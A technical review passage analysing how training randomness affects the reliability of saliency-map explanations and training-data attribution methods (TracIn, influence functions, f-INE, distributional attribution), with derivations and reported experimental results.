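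For each input, Ye and Farnia define a reference map as the average map over all training sets of size n and all training runs. The loss of a map is its distance from this reference. The stability error is the most that replacing one training example can change the expected loss on any input. They prove that the expected loss on new inputs exceeds the expected loss on training inputs by at most the stability error.

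The bound on the stability error assumes that the weight matrices and inputs have limited norms. It also assumes that, per unit of change in the weights, the training loss changes by at most L, the gradient of that loss by at most β (smoothness), and the attribution map by at most L′. The attribution map's loss is assumed never to exceed M, and training is assumed to use one example per step, with a step size of at most c/t at step t.

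The proof compares two networks, one trained on each dataset. They start from the same weights and at every step draw the example at the same position in their datasets, so they stay identical until they draw the replaced example. The probability of drawing it in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and in that case the proof uses the maximum loss M as the bound.

After step t₀, the networks usually draw the same example, and smoothness limits the growth of the distance between their weights to a factor of 1 + βc/t. With probability 1/n they draw the replaced example, which can push them apart by a further 2cL/t. Over T steps, the expected distance reaches at most

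2L/(β(n − 1)) · (T/t₀)^(βc)

Multiplying this by L′ bounds the change in the map. A larger t₀ makes this part smaller but raises t₀M/n, the allowance for an early draw. Choosing t₀ to balance the two gives

stability error ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cLL′)^(1/(βc+1)) · (TM)^(βc/(βc+1))

Ye and Farnia's bound has the factor 1 + βc, but substituting their t₀ gives 1 + 1/(βc). This error makes the bound too small when βc is below 1, by a factor of ten at βc = 0.1.

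The bound is very sensitive to βc. The table uses L = L′ = β = 1 and M = 2, with 50,000 examples and ten passes through the data.

| c | Bound on the stability error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 8.2 |

The last value is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 2. In general, the bound approaches TM/n as βc grows, so it becomes useless after about one pass through the data. Deep networks can easily have a large β. For ten layers with all norms equal to 1, Ye and Farnia's upper limit on β is 3,100. Guaranteeing that βc is at most 1 would then require a first step size of no more than about 0.0003, and smaller step sizes after that.

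Even a small bound would not limit the spread between training runs, because the two networks in the proof share their initial weights and their sequence of draws. In the model with one weight, replacing one of 1,000 examples with one whose zᵢ is higher by 2 raises w* by 0.002, and two runs with shared batches end 0.002 apart on average. The difference between two runs on identical data with separate batches has a standard deviation of 0.057, nearly 30 times as much. Collecting more data shrinks the 0.002 towards zero but does not change the 0.057.

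The definition of the stability error also leaves out this spread. For example, a training algorithm could ignore its data and set w to 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Half of all pairs of runs would then have opposite attributions. But the reference attribution would be 0, and every run would be at a distance of 1 from it whatever the dataset, so the stability error would be zero.

### What smoothing guarantees

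Ye and Farnia's bound for integrated gradients is 2C times the bound for the input gradient, where C is the largest possible length of an input. The factor 2C is the largest possible distance between an input and its baseline. Averaging the gradients along the path gives no improvement in the worst case.

For SmoothGrad, let σ now stand for the standard deviation of the noise added to the input. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which replaces derivatives with outputs:

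E[∇f(x + z)] = E[z · f(x + z)]/σ²

where z is the noise. It follows that if the outputs of two networks differ by D on the noisy copies of x (as a root mean square), their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most D/σ.

This step is more useful for mini-batch noise than the final theorem because it holds for any two networks, including two trained with different batches. The networks can even have almost equal predictions but very different gradients. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but its derivative by up to 10. With σ = 0.15, the SmoothGrad maps of the two functions differ by at most 0.07. However, the bound requires the outputs to agree on the noisy copies of the test images, which agreement on the original images does not guarantee.

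In the theorem, SmoothGrad's bound falls in proportion to σ^(−1/(βc+1)) as σ rises. Ye and Farnia's introduction describes an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but their proof gives that rate only for a convex training loss. For a non-convex loss, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29 per cent when βc = 1 and by 7 per cent when βc = 9.

They also state that SmoothGrad multiplies the input gradient's bound by a constant below 1, but whether the constant is below 1 depends on σ and the network. With k layers and all norms equal to 1, the constant is 1/((k − 1)σ) raised to the power 1/(βc + 1). At σ = 0.15, the base is 0.74 for ten layers but 6.7 for two, so SmoothGrad's bound is weaker than the input gradient's for the two-layer network.

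SmoothGrad has a clearer advantage in networks with ReLU units. A tiny change in the weights can switch such a unit on and make the input gradient jump. The input gradient therefore has no finite L′, and the proof for it needs a smoother activation function. The SmoothGrad proof depends on the network's outputs, which do not jump. For training, Ye and Farnia handle ReLU with a modified algorithm that averages the loss over small random changes to the weights.

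The stability error can fall without the ranking of features becoming more reliable. The theorem rescales the noisy inputs to a length of at most C, which limits the size of the output to F. By Stein's lemma, the SmoothGrad map then has a length of at most F/σ, so it shrinks towards zero as σ grows. Halving every score would halve the stability error without changing the order of the features in any run. In the model w·x without rescaling, the SmoothGrad score is w for every σ, and its standard deviation between runs remains 0.041.

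Smoothing also changes the map. Ye and Farnia call the expected distance between the smoothed and original maps the fidelity error and prove that it is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the norms of the weights. They conclude that fidelity gets worse as σ increases, but an upper bound alone cannot show this. For w·x, the fidelity error is zero at every σ. For an image with 150,528 input values and σ = 0.15, σ√m is 58, while two maps cannot differ by more than 2 if all norms are 1. The evidence for a loss of fidelity in images therefore has to come from experiments.

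### Experiments with separate training data

Measuring the stability error directly would require training a new network for each replaced example. Ye and Farnia instead trained pairs of networks on disjoint halves of a dataset, using ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. As they had predicted, the two networks' maps grew closer to each other and farther from the original maps as σ rose.

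Distances also fall when the values in the maps get smaller, so comparing the most important pixels is more informative. For 512 ImageNet test images, Ye and Farnia took the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index. They repeated the test on pairs of published networks with different training recipes or architectures. SmoothGrad used 100 noisy copies of each image, with a noise σ of 15 per cent of the pixel range.

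| Difference between the networks | Input gradient | Smoothed | Integrated gradients | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training recipe | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.141 |
| Architecture (ResNet50 and Swin-T) | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.088 |

Smoothing increased the overlap by a factor of about two or more in every row. Even so, an index of 0.122 means only about 109 of the 500 pixels are the same. Two random selections of 500 pixels from a 224 × 224 image would share about five.

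The gains were smaller on the structural similarity index, a measure of visual similarity. The index rose from 0.163 to 0.227 for the input gradients of networks trained on different data. It fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.846, for Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions using a late layer of the network.

Agreement was also low in other experiments with separate training data. Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, divided datasets into 2 to 16 disjoint parts and trained a network on each. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between maps was 0.37 with two parts and 0.28 with sixteen. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.12 and 0.03. The networks' predicted labels agreed more than their maps did.

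Choi and Farnia conclude that reliable maps require more training data than accurate predictions do, and the experiments are consistent with this. Their theoretical argument is weaker because they compare an upper bound for maps with one for classification, and a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error.

None of these experiments isolates mini-batch noise. Two networks with disjoint training data have different batches, but the networks would differ even if each had trained on its full dataset at every step.

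### Experiments with the same training data

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much attributions vary between networks trained on the same data. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each with its own initial weights and batches. The networks had similar validation accuracies, between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent.

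For each image, Woerl and colleagues averaged the 30 maps and divided the length of the average by the total standard deviation over all pixels. This signal-to-noise ratio R averaged 0.59 for the input gradient, so the noise was about 70 per cent larger than the signal. R also indicates how well two networks agree, since the cosine between their maps is roughly R²/(1 + R²). This follows because the expected dot product of two independent maps is the squared length of the mean map, and the expected squared length of one map is that plus the variance.

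| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate cosine between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 0.85 |

SHAP, which scores features by comparing outputs with and without them, has the lowest ratio. It may still describe a single network well. As Woerl and colleagues note, a method that closely follows what one network does may also pick up more of that network's peculiarities.

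Smoothing made little difference on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ratio for integrated gradients from 0.74 to 0.79, a much smaller gain than in Ye and Farnia's experiments, where it doubled the overlap. The two teams used different measures and networks, so their results do not contradict each other, but the benefit of smoothing varies between settings.

The ratios are slightly too high because the average of 30 maps still contains noise. Its squared length exceeds that of the true mean by a thirtieth of the variance, on average. Maps of pure noise would therefore have a ratio of about 0.18, and correcting for the excess lowers the ratio of 0.59 to about 0.56.

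To separate the two sources of variation, Woerl and colleagues also trained a group of networks from the same initial weights. The average ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the initial weights varied. From these figures, we can roughly calculate how much each source contributes.

Let V₀ be the variance due to the initial weights and V₁ the variance due to batches and other random choices during training, both relative to the squared length of the overall mean map. When the initial weights vary, 1/(V₀ + V₁) = 0.694². When they are fixed, the mean map includes their particular effect, so (1 + V₀)/V₁ = 0.830². Solving gives V₀ = 0.25 and V₁ = 1.82, which attributes about 88 per cent of the variance to what happens after initialisation.

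The exact share is uncertain, because the calculation uses ratios averaged over images and assumes that the one starting point is typical. But fixing the initial weights clearly left most of the noise. Reproducing an explanation therefore requires reproducing the batches as well as saving the random seed for the initial weights.

The architecture also mattered. Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of width and depth on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. The ratio rose with width and fell with depth. Adding ReLU units or max-pooling reduced it sharply. Networks with a convex training loss were among the most stable, which fits the example with one weight, where convexity keeps every run close to the same minimum.

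### Step size, batch size and retraining

Explanations can become outdated when a company retrains its model. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan mainly because of their low salary, then deploy a model that relies mainly on the credit score. Meyer, Ley and colleagues studied this problem in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), using networks with five layers of 50 units each. They trained a network on tabular data, added noise to the data and trained again from the same initial weights.

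Meyer and colleagues compared the two networks' attributions on a dataset of 9,871 loan applications. The three most important features and their signs matched for only 7 per cent of applicants with the input gradient, but for 90 per cent with SmoothGrad.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches both made the gradients less stable. The formula for one weight predicts the same direction, since the weight's variance is roughly proportional to η/B. Meyer and colleagues propose a different reason for the effect of batch size. They kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so smaller batches meant more steps and so more chances for the two networks to diverge. Keeping the number of steps fixed instead would help distinguish the two explanations.

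The experiment also does not isolate the effect of batch order. The data always changed between the two networks, so some difference would have remained even with the same examples in the same order.

Weight decay greatly reduced the average distance between the gradients. In data on life expectancy by country, the distance was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a coefficient of 0.001 and 0.003 with 0.01. In the example with two identical features, weight decay makes runs from different starting points end at the same weights, which suggests one reason for the drop. Part of the drop may also come from smaller gradients, which are closer together even when they point in different directions. However, agreement on the five most important features also improved, and that measure does not depend on the size of the gradients.

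The two 2023 studies tested convolutional image classifiers and tabular networks, all small by current standards. Neither tested language models, so their figures are not reliable estimates for a large transformer.

### Larger steps and flatter minima

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, find that high learning rates, which made gradients less stable in Meyer and colleagues' experiments, can make attributions more robust to attack. They argue that larger steps lead training to flatter minima, where an attacker's small changes to the input affect the attributions less.

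The model with one weight shows why large steps rule out sharp minima. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature, so the weight settles only if h is below 2/η. This limit is 20 when η = 0.1 and 4 when η = 0.5.

Small batches make the limit stricter when curvature varies between examples. If its standard deviation is s, each step multiplies the expected squared distance by

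(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B

apart from the additive noise. With η = 0.1, h = 10 and s = 30, the multiplier is 0.28 for batches of 32 but 2.25 for batches of 4. The small batches would drive the weight away from a minimum where the larger ones let it settle.

These limits concern curvature with respect to the weights, while robustness to input changes depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because weights and inputs multiply each other. For a function φ(w·x), the second derivative is x²φ″ with respect to w and w²φ″ with respect to x. If training lowers the first, it also lowers the second, unless w²/x² increases enough to offset the reduction.

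Mehrpanah and colleagues' theorem states a version of this for deep networks: among solutions found with two constant learning rates, the higher rate gives an approximately equal or lower expected maximum curvature with respect to the input. It has three premises:

- Training is close to convergence, in a regime where a linear approximation describes its stability.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in the weights and inputs, which rules out ReLU units.
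- A sum over layers that generalises x²/w² does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The team checked the third premise on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, where the sum did rise with the learning rate.

In the main experiments, they attacked each input to rotate its attribution map as far as possible while keeping the prediction similar. Their sensitivity score is close to 0 if the map's direction stays the same and can reach about 2 if it reverses. Raising the learning rate reduced the average score of a ResNet50 on Imagenette from 0.61 to 0.10, which corresponds to a drop in rotation from about 36 degrees to 6. Accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. For a vision transformer, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Attributions based on a transformer's attention weights often did not benefit, and some became less robust.

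The ResNet50 uses ReLU units and its learning rate decayed during training, so the experiment falls outside the theorem's assumptions. It also varied the learning rate rather than the batch size, so it did not measure the specific contribution of mini-batch noise.

These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues. Mehrpanah and colleagues changed the input of one network, while Meyer and colleagues compared two networks on the same input. The stability of a network's explanations when its input changes does not limit how much they differ from another network's. A high learning rate could therefore make each network's explanations harder to attack but less consistent between training runs.

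### Averaging over several networks

Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of tens of independently trained networks. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of networks, so averaging 30 maps raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. For the input gradient on Imagenette, the ratio would rise from 0.59 to 3.2. The averages of two separate groups of 30 networks would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.26 for two single networks.

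When the goal is to learn about the phenomenon in the data, such as which tissue features predict a tumour's response to treatment, the choice of batches is irrelevant and averaging it out makes sense. The average still depends on the architecture, the training settings and the dataset. Woerl and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, so their average does not remove the data's sampling error.

Averaging scores over training runs is less suitable for explaining the decision of one deployed network. If the weight w in the earlier function averages 2 over many runs but is 1.2 in the deployed network, the average scores rank feature 2 first, while the deployed network's scores rank feature 1 first. A doctor who wants to know why the deployed network made its prediction needs that network's scores, even if they are unusual among training runs.

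The hospital could instead deploy all the networks and average their outputs. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the mean of the networks' input gradients is exactly the input gradient of the deployed system. The same is true of integrated gradients with a common baseline and of SmoothGrad with exact expectations. This equality requires the hospital to average the same outputs that the maps explain. It fails if the hospital averages probabilities while the maps explain the scores before the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. It also fails if the hospital takes absolute values of each network's map before averaging.

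An average can also hide disagreement between networks. In the example with two identical features, half the networks might end with weights (1.5, 0.5) and half with (0.5, 1.5). The average, (1, 1), correctly describes the averaged system but none of its members. A hospital that deploys a single network can still use the other runs as a check. If the features rank differently in those runs, the deployed network's ranking describes that network but is weak evidence about the disease.

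## Attributing predictions to training examples

Training data attribution scores how much each training example contributed to a model's loss or output on a chosen test example. It can help find, for instance, mislabelled records that may have contributed to a hospital network's misdiagnosis of a patient. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the network again without the example and measures how much the loss on the test example rises. This takes an extra training run for every example, so most methods estimate the scores from parameter gradients instead.

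### TracIn and the first-order expansion

The simplest of these methods is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derive from a single training step. Suppose that step t uses one training example z, so it changes the weights by −ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ; z). If the step is small, the loss on a test example z′ changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

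ℓ(θₜ₊₁; z′) − ℓ(θₜ; z′) ≈ −ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ; z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ; z)

The step therefore lowers the test loss by about the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up this quantity over all the steps that used z:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ; z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ; z)

A positive score means that training on z lowered the test loss. With mini-batches, each term also has a factor of 1/B.

Pruthi and colleagues checked the expansion on a 240,000-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

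The full sum requires the weights at every step, so in practice people use the checkpoint version given earlier. Pruthi and colleagues consider it an advantage that this version ignores the order in which the run visited the examples, which would change in another run. However, the checkpoints themselves still depend on that order.

### The same example at another time

A model with one weight w shows how much the order of training examples can matter. Let the loss on an example with value z be ½(w − z)², so its gradient is w − z. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5 and uses two examples, A and C, one per step. A, C and the test example all have the value 2. The first step moves w from 0 to 1 and the second moves it to 1.5, whichever example comes first.

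| | A first | A second |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn score of A | 2 | 0.5 |
| Actual fall in test loss at A's step | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Rise in final test loss if A's step is left out | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A's TracIn score is four times as high when A comes first, because both gradients are then twice as long. But leaving A out has the same effect in either order, since training on C alone would take w to 1.

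With batches of two, A's score also depends on which examples share its batches. Suppose A is in both batches. If C is with A in the first, w moves to 1 and A's total is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If an example D with the value −2 is there instead, the gradients of A and D cancel, w stays at 0 and A's total is 1 + 1 = 2.

The batch also makes it unclear how to divide the actual fall in loss among its examples. In the first batch, A's half of the update and C's half would each lower the loss by 0.875 alone, but together they lower it by 1.5, not 1.75. Pruthi and colleagues therefore define an exact version of TracIn only for steps with one example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic, because training that way would be far too slow.

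The order of training examples matters in real networks too. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Reshuffling the data also considerably changed the sets of influential examples found by TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients.

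### One run or the average over runs

As with saliency maps, whether such differences count as noise depends on the question. If a developer wants to know why a deployed model made an error, the initial weights and batch order of the run that trained it are part of the answer. Noise then comes only from computations after training, such as the batches that LiSSA draws or rounding differences between GPU runs.

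A curator who wants to delete harmful examples before training the next model needs to know how examples will affect future runs. Those runs will have new initial weights and new batches, so the target is the average effect over both. In the example with single steps, A's TracIn score averages 1.25 over the two orders, and the score from each run differs from that average by 0.75.

For the developer's question, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use trajectory-specific leave-one-out. They remove z from the step s that used it, keep every other example in its place and compare the final test losses. A first-order approximation of the difference is

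ηₛ ∇ℓ(θ_T; z′) · [∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇ℓ(θₛ; z)

where θ_T are the final weights and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss at step t. The product runs over all steps after s. Each factor carries the change through one more step, just as 1 − ηh did for the single weight in the previous section. For A, the formula gives 0.25 in both orders, compared with the exact 0.375. The gap comes from the large step size. With steps of 0.05, the formula is within 3 per cent.

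Later examples can reduce the effect of an earlier one. If A were the only example, leaving it out would raise the final loss by 1.5, but with C after it, leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.375. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect for an early text about quantum computing, which matters less if the model later reads similar texts. If D replaces C, the order matters for leave-one-out as well. Leaving A out raises the loss by 1.375 when A comes before D and by 3.375 when A comes after D.

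In language models, an example's influence also depends systematically on when it appears in training. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on one per cent of the Pile, a large text collection. The average influence of a batch on the final loss was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose again towards the end. A random shuffle therefore determines both an example's neighbours and whether it falls in a period of high influence.

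Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found nearly the opposite pattern with another measure. They score an example by how far its share of the update moves the weights towards their final values. For Pythia-1.4B, this score was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000. The two results are compatible because a step can move the weights closer to their final values without lowering the loss much.

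In this measure, an example's neighbours affect its score directly. If Δ is the whole update, Δ_k the part due to example k and θ* the final weights, the score is

2Δ_k · (θ* − θₜ) − Δ_k · Δ

The last term includes the inner products with the other examples' parts of the update. For the same final weight, A would score 0.5 lower if it shared the first batch with C instead of D. In practice, Nishida and colleagues have access only to saved checkpoints, so they treat all the training between two checkpoints as one large batch. On the smallest Pythia model, the resulting scores had a correlation with the exact scores of 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

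Their main finding was that literature contributed more early in training, while science and technology contributed more later. This held broadly across 18 models, including groups that differed only in data order or only in initial weights. So findings about whole subject areas can be stable even when the scores of individual texts are not.

### Influence on a distribution of models

Even with the exact average, a curator may not know which example to delete. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the means are equal. A curator who retrains once should remove the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

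Their solution, f-INE, scores an example by how easily a statistical test can distinguish training runs that include it from runs that don't. They argue that because training has so many steps, this test approaches one between two normal distributions. They can then rank all examples by a single number, the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

However, their composition theorem gives only an upper limit on the influence over a whole run, so a higher limit does not necessarily mean a higher influence. The algorithm also samples from the steps of only one run, so it cannot capture variation due to the initial weights. The scores were much more consistent between shuffles than those of the other methods, but consistent scores can still be inaccurate.

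Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a more general definition. Training on a dataset with random initial weights and batches produces a distribution of models. Let m be a measurement on a trained model, for instance its loss on one test example. The distributional influence of a training example is then

Δ(distribution of m with the example, distribution of m without it)

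where Δ now stands for any measure of the difference between two distributions. The difference in means gives the average leave-one-out effect. The change in variance identifies examples that make training runs more or less alike. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other, responds to both.

Suppose m is 0 in every run with a certain training example, but without it m is 1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half. Removing the example leaves the mean of m unchanged but raises its variance from 0 to 1. Similarly, in a small regression task, removing one example shifted the mean prediction most, while removing another changed the distribution most, by making the predictions much more uncertain.

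To avoid retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiate through the run, a technique called unrolled differentiation. Give the example z_k a weight of 1 − ε whenever it appears in a batch, and let rₜ be the derivative of the weights with respect to ε. This response starts at zero and changes at each step according to

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + (ηₜ/B) ∇ℓ(θₜ; z_k)

with the last term present only if the batch contains z_k. Adding the final response to the final weights approximates the result of the same run without the example. Doing this for many runs gives approximate samples from the distribution without it.

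### When influence functions are the limit

Influence functions skip the run and use only its end point. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at a minimum θ*, removing one of n examples moves the weights by approximately

(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*; z_k)

In the model with one weight, the estimated shift is (w* − z_k)/n. For an example 2 above the mean of 1,000 examples, the estimate is −0.002, while the exact shift is −0.002002. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for deep networks.

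The main theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues drops the single minimum. In almost every run that converges to a local minimum, the response approaches the influence function at that minimum plus a component along flat directions, in which the loss has no curvature. (They leave out the factor 1/n and apply it afterwards.) The theorem has these premises:

- The second derivatives of the training loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and change at a bounded rate.
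- The step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. Each batch is an independent draw.
- The weights and the response stay bounded.
- At the local minima, the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions.
- The curvature in all other directions stays above some positive limit.
- Close to the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges uniformly, along paths of limited length.

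Networks with ReLU units violate the first premise. The second rules out a constant step size, and a language model that sees each text only once stops training long before the limit. The third premise includes part of what one would want to prove, since the response diverges if the weights converge to a saddle point, a stationary point from which moving in some direction still lowers the loss.

The step-size premise also explains when batch order stops mattering. Every later step shrinks the effect of an earlier visit to an example, and because the step sizes add up to infinity, the effect of any single visit fades to zero, as does the noise around the minimum. Batches can then affect the score only through the minimum the run reaches and the component along flat directions. Wang and colleagues object that influence functions give two copies of an example the same score regardless of when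 they appeared in training. The objection holds for a single pass through the data, but equal scores are correct for endless training with shrinking steps.

On UCI Concrete, a small regression dataset, the correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90 per cent late in training. The correlation was higher with smaller steps. The flat directions had little effect on the measurements in this test.

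A second theorem assumes that the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which their probability falls exponentially as their loss rises. Influence functions then give the best small shift from the distribution with the training example to the one without it. But this result too holds only in a limit where all the weights lie at the lowest loss, so we can conclude little from it about runs that mini-batch noise keeps away from a minimum.

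### Batches and initial weights

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) made an early attempt to separate the two sources of randomness. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on 150 MNIST images of three digits, and another on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it, taking five late checkpoints from each of ten runs. In one set of runs they varied the initial weights, and in the other they kept the initial weights fixed and reshuffled the batches.

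The table gives the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images. With a well-calibrated test, the p-values for training images that had no effect would average 0.5.

| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out retraining | TracIn |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.363 |
| MNIST, batches | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10, batches | 0.487 | 0.517 |

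Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initial weights cause more variation than batch shuffling. The difference is large on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 reshuffling alone hid most effects. Larger networks were more sensitive to the batches. On MNIST, the average p-value for retraining with reshuffled batches rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when a third layer was added, and to 0.786 with a vision transformer. For saliency maps, the figures of Woerl and colleagues suggested that batch shuffling causes more variation than initial weights.

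The significant results warrant some caution. The text reports MNIST p-values below 0.005 under reshuffling, but the table gives 0.025 for retraining. The printed test also divides the variance by 2,500, the number of ways to pair a model trained with the image with one trained without it. There are only 50 models of each kind, so the standard error is about seven times too small.

One method, which compares only the directions of the gradients, had a p-value of 0.003 on MNIST when the initial weights varied. Nguyen and colleagues rightly treat this as a warning, because if an image's effect varies between runs, a score that hardly varies does not describe that effect.

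They also found that no method's average scores correlated with the average effects from retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that such results don't necessarily mean the methods are wrong, because the effect of one example is tiny compared with the noise. In the single-weight model from the previous section, the differences between runs were nearly 30 times the effect of one example, so it would take about 3,300 runs with the example and 3,300 without it for that effect to be twice its standard error.

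### Errors within a single run

When attribution concerns one particular training run, the random draw of batches need not cause any error, because a method can replay the batches and step sizes from the training log. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They compared estimated scores with exact trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects, obtained by retraining, and found that the choice of optimiser caused much more error.

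Most formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set each update. Removing an example also changes these averages, and the change persists after the step that used the example. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and exact effects for models trained with AdamW.

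| Model and data | Step size | Formula for plain descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula improved every result, but most of the disagreement remained when step sizes were large. Nearly all of this remaining disagreement came from the first-order estimate of how the weights change. That estimate is exact in the model with one weight because the curvature is constant, but in a deep network, removing an example changes the curvature at every later step, and the errors add up. The errors were largest for large step sizes and for examples from early in training. When only a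 few steps remained, the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly.

A longer horizon is not always better. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training data for the MNIST network, the best horizon was 5 steps with a step size of 0.01 and 25 steps with a step size of 0.0001.

### Noise in tests by retraining

The linear datamodelling score is the standard test of how well attributions predict a model's average output over training runs. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, usually halves, and predict the model's output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. They then retrain on each subset several times and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the average outputs. Removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, so the effect is easier to measure.

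It still contains noise, which Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, divide into three parts. The first is training noise. Let λ be the variance of the output between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the expected output between subsets. Averaging R runs per subset leaves λ/R of this noise, which multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by

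1/√(1 + λ/R)

Even perfect predictions cannot score higher than this factor. With the median values of λ that Vary and colleagues measured, it comes to:

| Data and model | λ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The CIFAR-10 network started from new random weights in each run, whereas GPT-2 always started from the same pretrained weights. GPT-2's training noise therefore comes only from the order of the data and from dropout, which switches off random units during training. The study did not vary the CIFAR-10 network's initial weights and batches separately, so the gap between 3.43 and 0.39 does not show how much either contributed.

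The second part is noise in the attribution scores, which can arise, for instance, when they come from only one trained model. This noise lowers the correlation in the same way, with the number of averaged attribution models in place of R. The third part is a bias from using a limited number of subsets. For normally distributed data and a true rank correlation of 0.48, the average estimate is too low by about 0.09 with 4 subsets and 0.014 with 32.

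Vary and colleagues correct for all three errors. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate and subtract the training noise. They tested the correction on 300 subsets with 40 runs each for CIFAR-10, and on 400 subsets with 20 runs each for the two language tasks. It reproduced the usual score, computed from five runs per subset, with two to five times fewer retrainings. On CIFAR-10, correcting the third error made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as those from 96.

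Their λ also gives a rough estimate of the noise for single examples. If the effects of the examples are additive and average close to zero, drawing a random half of the examples produces a variance equal to a quarter of the sum of the squared effects. The training noise of one run is then about 200 times the typical effect of one image for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and about 20 times the typical effect of one text chunk for the 4,656 chunks of WikiText-2. The same scores can therefore pass a test that uses random halves and appear useless in a test that removes one example at a time.

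### Averaging a biased formula

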